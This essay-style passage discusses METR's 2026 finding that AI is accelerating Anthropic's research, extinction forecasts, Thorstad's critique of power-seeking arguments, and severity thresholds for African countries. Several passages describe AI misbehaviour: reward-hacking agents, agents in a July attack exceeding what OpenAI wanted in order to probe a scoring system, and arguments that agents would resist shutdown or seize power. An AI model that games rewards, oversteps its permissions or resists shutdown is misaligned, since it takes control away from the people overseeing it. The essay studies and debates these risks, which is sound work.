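From August to October 2026 METR also examined whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It had access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings of METR's report, published on 5 November, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone is 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

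METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stresses how uncertain that number is. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and METR understands that AI cannot yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training.

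Some of the more dramatic estimates of AI's productivity gains deserve little weight. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. Anthropic likewise admits in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

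METR's own estimate could also be too high. The benchmark index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Worse, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but replies in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

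So the public has to trust METR. The organisation accepts free access to models from the companies it assesses, but no payment for the assessments, and it has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its case about the catastrophic risk from automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks Anthropic's August public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

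The November findings weaken one form of the charge that catastrophic risk is speculative. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan objected in 2023 that extinction depends on a scientific advance nobody can anticipate. If AI is already accelerating the research that produces better AI, large advances may come from continuing work that companies measure and plan for, and may come sooner than regulators expect. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it is not confident of this and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Faster progress on well-specified tasks also does not show that the resulting systems will be uncontrollable, let alone kill anyone.

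Critics can also find support in these events. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, in the same weeks that METR was finding that his company had sped up. Those who suspect that warnings like his help to attract investors can also point out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What forecasters expect

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, updated its predictions. The Daily Maverick essay reports that the group expects AI to outperform leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that systems able to automate virtually all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 expected a much longer wait. Their median date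 for systems better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2050, assuming such systems arrive this century. The two groups were predicting slightly different things, but differences in wording can hardly explain a gap of more than twenty years.

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive don't give the probability that it will cause extinction, and forecasts of that probability are rarer. In a tournament that the same institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Both numbers are far above the one in ten million that Price suggested as an upper limit. However, they predate ChatGPT, and skill at predicting elections may not help much in predicting an event that has never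 happened. The eightfold gap between the two groups is better evidence that the risk is poorly understood than that it is any particular size.

Some well-informed people have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress. According to the blogger thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. Thezvi also argues that very fast self-improvement would probably kill everyone. Even if he is right about the speed, that claim depends on what the systems would do.

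### Would capable systems seize power?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the best-known argument about what such systems would do. He takes it in a version by Joe Carlsmith, which holds that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI agents of the relevant power.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
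4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in ways that have large effects.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The third and fourth steps usually rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad divides this idea into three increasingly strong claims: power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals; many agents would therefore seek it; and many would seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Carlsmith needs the strongest claim, which does not follow from the weakest. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

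Defenders of the argument say that an AI system may lack such scruples, because developers can easily reward the wrong thing during training. In one experiment, an agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that no such example comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs, and that many involve very simple systems. Modern language models encode a good deal of knowledge about morality. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons.

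Thorstad is right that putting a bucket over someone's head is far from ruling the world, but the conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. It shows how a model responds when a philosopher asks about an atrocity, and a model may behave differently in the middle of a long task. The models behind the July attack could presumably have explained why one should not break into a company's computers. The attack also gives Thorstad some support, though. The agents went well beyond what OpenAI wanted, but apparently they did so to learn about a scoring system, and nothing suggests that they sought permanent control of humanity.

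Researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as an agent's ability to reach valuable states in the future, and aim to show that for most possible goals, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Being switched off would leave an agent with no options, so many agents would have a reason to avoid it. Thorstad thinks this argument also fails to establish the strongest claim. An agent could resist being switched off without wanting to rule anyone, and developers do not pick goals at random from all the possible ones.

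If Thorstad is right, the main argument for extinction by a power-seeking AI has a serious gap. He does not claim to have shown that such an AI is impossible, and a danger can be real before anyone has a good argument for it. His objection does not apply to misuse, because people who used a model to design a pathogen would supply the motive themselves. "Speculative" therefore fairly describes extinction through loss of control, but not AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, which are already happening. Attacks that kill thousands fall in between, since the methods exist but nobody has yet carried out such an attack with AI.

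### How large a loss is severe?

An African government can consider how a smaller disaster would affect it without settling whether AI could cause human extinction. Ireri and colleagues define a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP). Anthropic and OpenAI set their economic thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars, while laws in California and New York use $1 billion. São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa, has a GDP of about $822 million, so even the loss of a full year's output would not reach the threshold in the state laws. Under the 5 per cent rule, its threshold would be around $40 million.

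They also compare the effects of a $200 billion loss on Kenya and Britain. For Kenya, the loss would be about one and a half times annual output, and they expect it would exhaust the country's reserves and require a bailout lasting decades. For Britain, it would be about 6 per cent of annual output, which reserves, insurance and borrowing could cover. Britain's loss would still count as severe under their rule, which measures losses against the size of each country's economy.

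They do not scale deaths in the same way. They chose the number with African wars and massacres in mind, and they also count hundreds of deaths within weeks. But two thousand deaths would be nearly 1 per cent of São Tomé's population and about a thousandth of 1 per cent of Nigeria's. A fixed number is a poor measure of whether a country's hospitals could cope, though one can defend it on the ground that every life counts equally.

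Like Liu and colleagues, they treat risk as a combination of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, which they illustrate with malaria. From 1955, the World Health Organization led a campaign to eradicate the disease. It worked in many regions but failed in Africa, although the hazard was the same. Many more people were exposed there, and health services were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication.

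A medical AI system could fail for similar reasons. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what universal coverage would need. These shortages are the reason for bringing in the tools. They also leave fewer people to notice a tool's mistakes, so a mistake that a hospital in London would catch could spread through a district in Rwanda.

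### A payment network goes down

To see how the definition works, suppose that attackers use an AI agent to disable the mobile-money system through which most Kenyans pay and get paid, and that the country's output falls by half for 37 days. Kenya produces about $130 billion a year, or $356 million a day, so it would lose about $6.6 billion, which is less than 0.01 per cent of the world's annual output. The table compares this loss with the loss from an equally long disruption in São Tomé.

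| | Kenya | São Tomé and Príncipe |
|---|---|---|
| Annual output | $130 billion | $822 million |
| Loss from 37 days at half output | $6.6 billion | $42 million |
| Share of annual output | 5.1 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
| Severe for Anthropic and OpenAI (hundreds of billions)? | No | No |
| Severe in California and New York ($1 billion)? | Yes | No |
| Severe for Ireri and colleagues (5 per cent of GDP)? | Yes | Yes |

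The hazard here is the attack. The vulnerability might be the lack of a backup network, and the exposure is the share of wages and trade that passes through the existing one. A Kenyan regulator can do little about the hazard, since the model may be American and the attackers could be anywhere. But it can require a backup network, which would also help if an ordinary software fault took down the existing one.

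Ireri and colleagues add two tests that a harm must pass besides crossing the threshold. One is suddenness, meaning that the harm has to come fast enough to overwhelm a country's usual ways of coping. The payment failure passes, but they would class a thousand deaths spread over a decade as a societal impact of AI. Orembo's credit scores would also fail the test, as would Kasirzadeh's accumulating disruptions until the last one set off a collapse. Ireri and colleagues say that slow harms need different methods, which is reasonable. But an African safety institute that adopted only this definition would test for payment failures and miss the unlawful welfare decisions, and the critics would be right to complain.

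The other test, amplification, is whether the harm would have occurred without frontier AI. If a skilled gang could have disabled the network unaided, the case does not count. This directs scarce money to where AI makes the difference. The test is hard to apply to the attacks that the Swiss and British agencies describe, because a human attacker could have exploited almost any one of those weaknesses, but AI increases the number of attempts. An evaluator who considered each attack separately might conclude that AI had caused none of them, even if the number of successful attacks had doubled. It would be better to apply the test to a year's attacks together.

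Ireri and colleagues do not think Africa has its own kind of misalignment. Developers in Lagos and London train models with the same mathematics and mostly the same architectures. The data differ, but unfamiliar data only expose flaws the model already had. A flaw shared by all models could still cause trouble more often in Kiswahili than in English, and do more damage where hospitals are weaker. If Ireri and colleagues are right, African researchers who test a model in neglected languages and conditions may discover faults that matter to everyone who uses it. That would give African scientists a role in research on loss of control that does not depend on Africa being a special case.

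### African reactions in late 2026

The Daily Maverick essay of 27 November is by someone who divides their time between AI research and discussions with government and industry. The author complains that South Africans talk about privacy and retraining as if today's institutions would survive whatever AI becomes. The author argues that AI could do much of the economy's mental work and drive its own development within five to ten years, and that building the capacity to manage this takes years. The essay therefore recommends that South Africa test its economic policies against such scenarios, train independent experts to evaluate advanced systems, and do its own fundamental research.

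The author takes extinction seriously but, like the critics, objects to South Africa importing models and supplying "datasets for others to exploit". The author cites a study of American payrolls in which employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work, but concedes that such studies cannot show how much of the change AI caused. Most of the proposals would have some value even if forecasts of rapid AI progress were wrong, because South Africa already uses AI systems and has few independent experts to evaluate them.

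Éric Essono Tsimi, a Cameroonian writer and scholar at Northwestern University, is more suspicious of the people who raise the alarm. allAfrica published his comments in October, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. Essono Tsimi accepts that such a resignation can be an act of conscience, but he worries that stories about the end of the world lead people to believe that only a few insiders can prevent it and should therefore have exceptional power. He points out that a coherent scenario is not necessarily a likely one, and that the fame of those who signed the extinction statement does not show that the danger is real.

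He also reaffirms the core claim of the present-harms-first critique, that a future catastrophe must not hide harm people have already suffered. Yet he does not ask anyone to stop studying extreme risks. He wants employees to be free to dissent, public authorities to have their own expertise, and military and other potentially life-threatening uses to be examined separately. He says the companies that build AI must not be the only ones who define its dangers and the remedies.

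For METR's November report, Anthropic decided which evidence of its own acceleration the public could see. METR has more freedom under a separate arrangement, which Anthropic announced three weeks before that report. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees now have office space and internal access at the company and may publish without its approval, subject to limited redactions. But METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and no African authority has comparable access. To meet Essono Tsimi's demand for public expertise, governments would need a right of entry that does not depend on an invitation.

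Mbali Hlophe, an African National Congress member of the provincial legislature in Gauteng, South Africa, had already suggested how African governments might obtain such concessions. In a March 2026 article in Daily Maverick, she compares the race for AGI with the mining economy that drew on dispossessed Black workers, and describes Congolese miners, some of them children, digging cobalt by hand in tunnels that collapse. She wants the African Union to hold a summit on AGI. She argues that governments should then make access to cobalt, platinum, lithium and graphite conditional on international AI safety standards and on investment in African research and skills.

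A coalition like the one Abungu and colleagues propose would then have something to withhold. This argument also uses the critics' own evidence of extraction to support stricter control of frontier AI. But Hlophe overstates the leverage when she writes that the AI supply chain would collapse without these minerals, since several of them also come from other continents. An export ban would hurt carmakers and battery firms as well as AI companies, and the Congolese miners would probably lose their income before any laboratory in California changed its plans.
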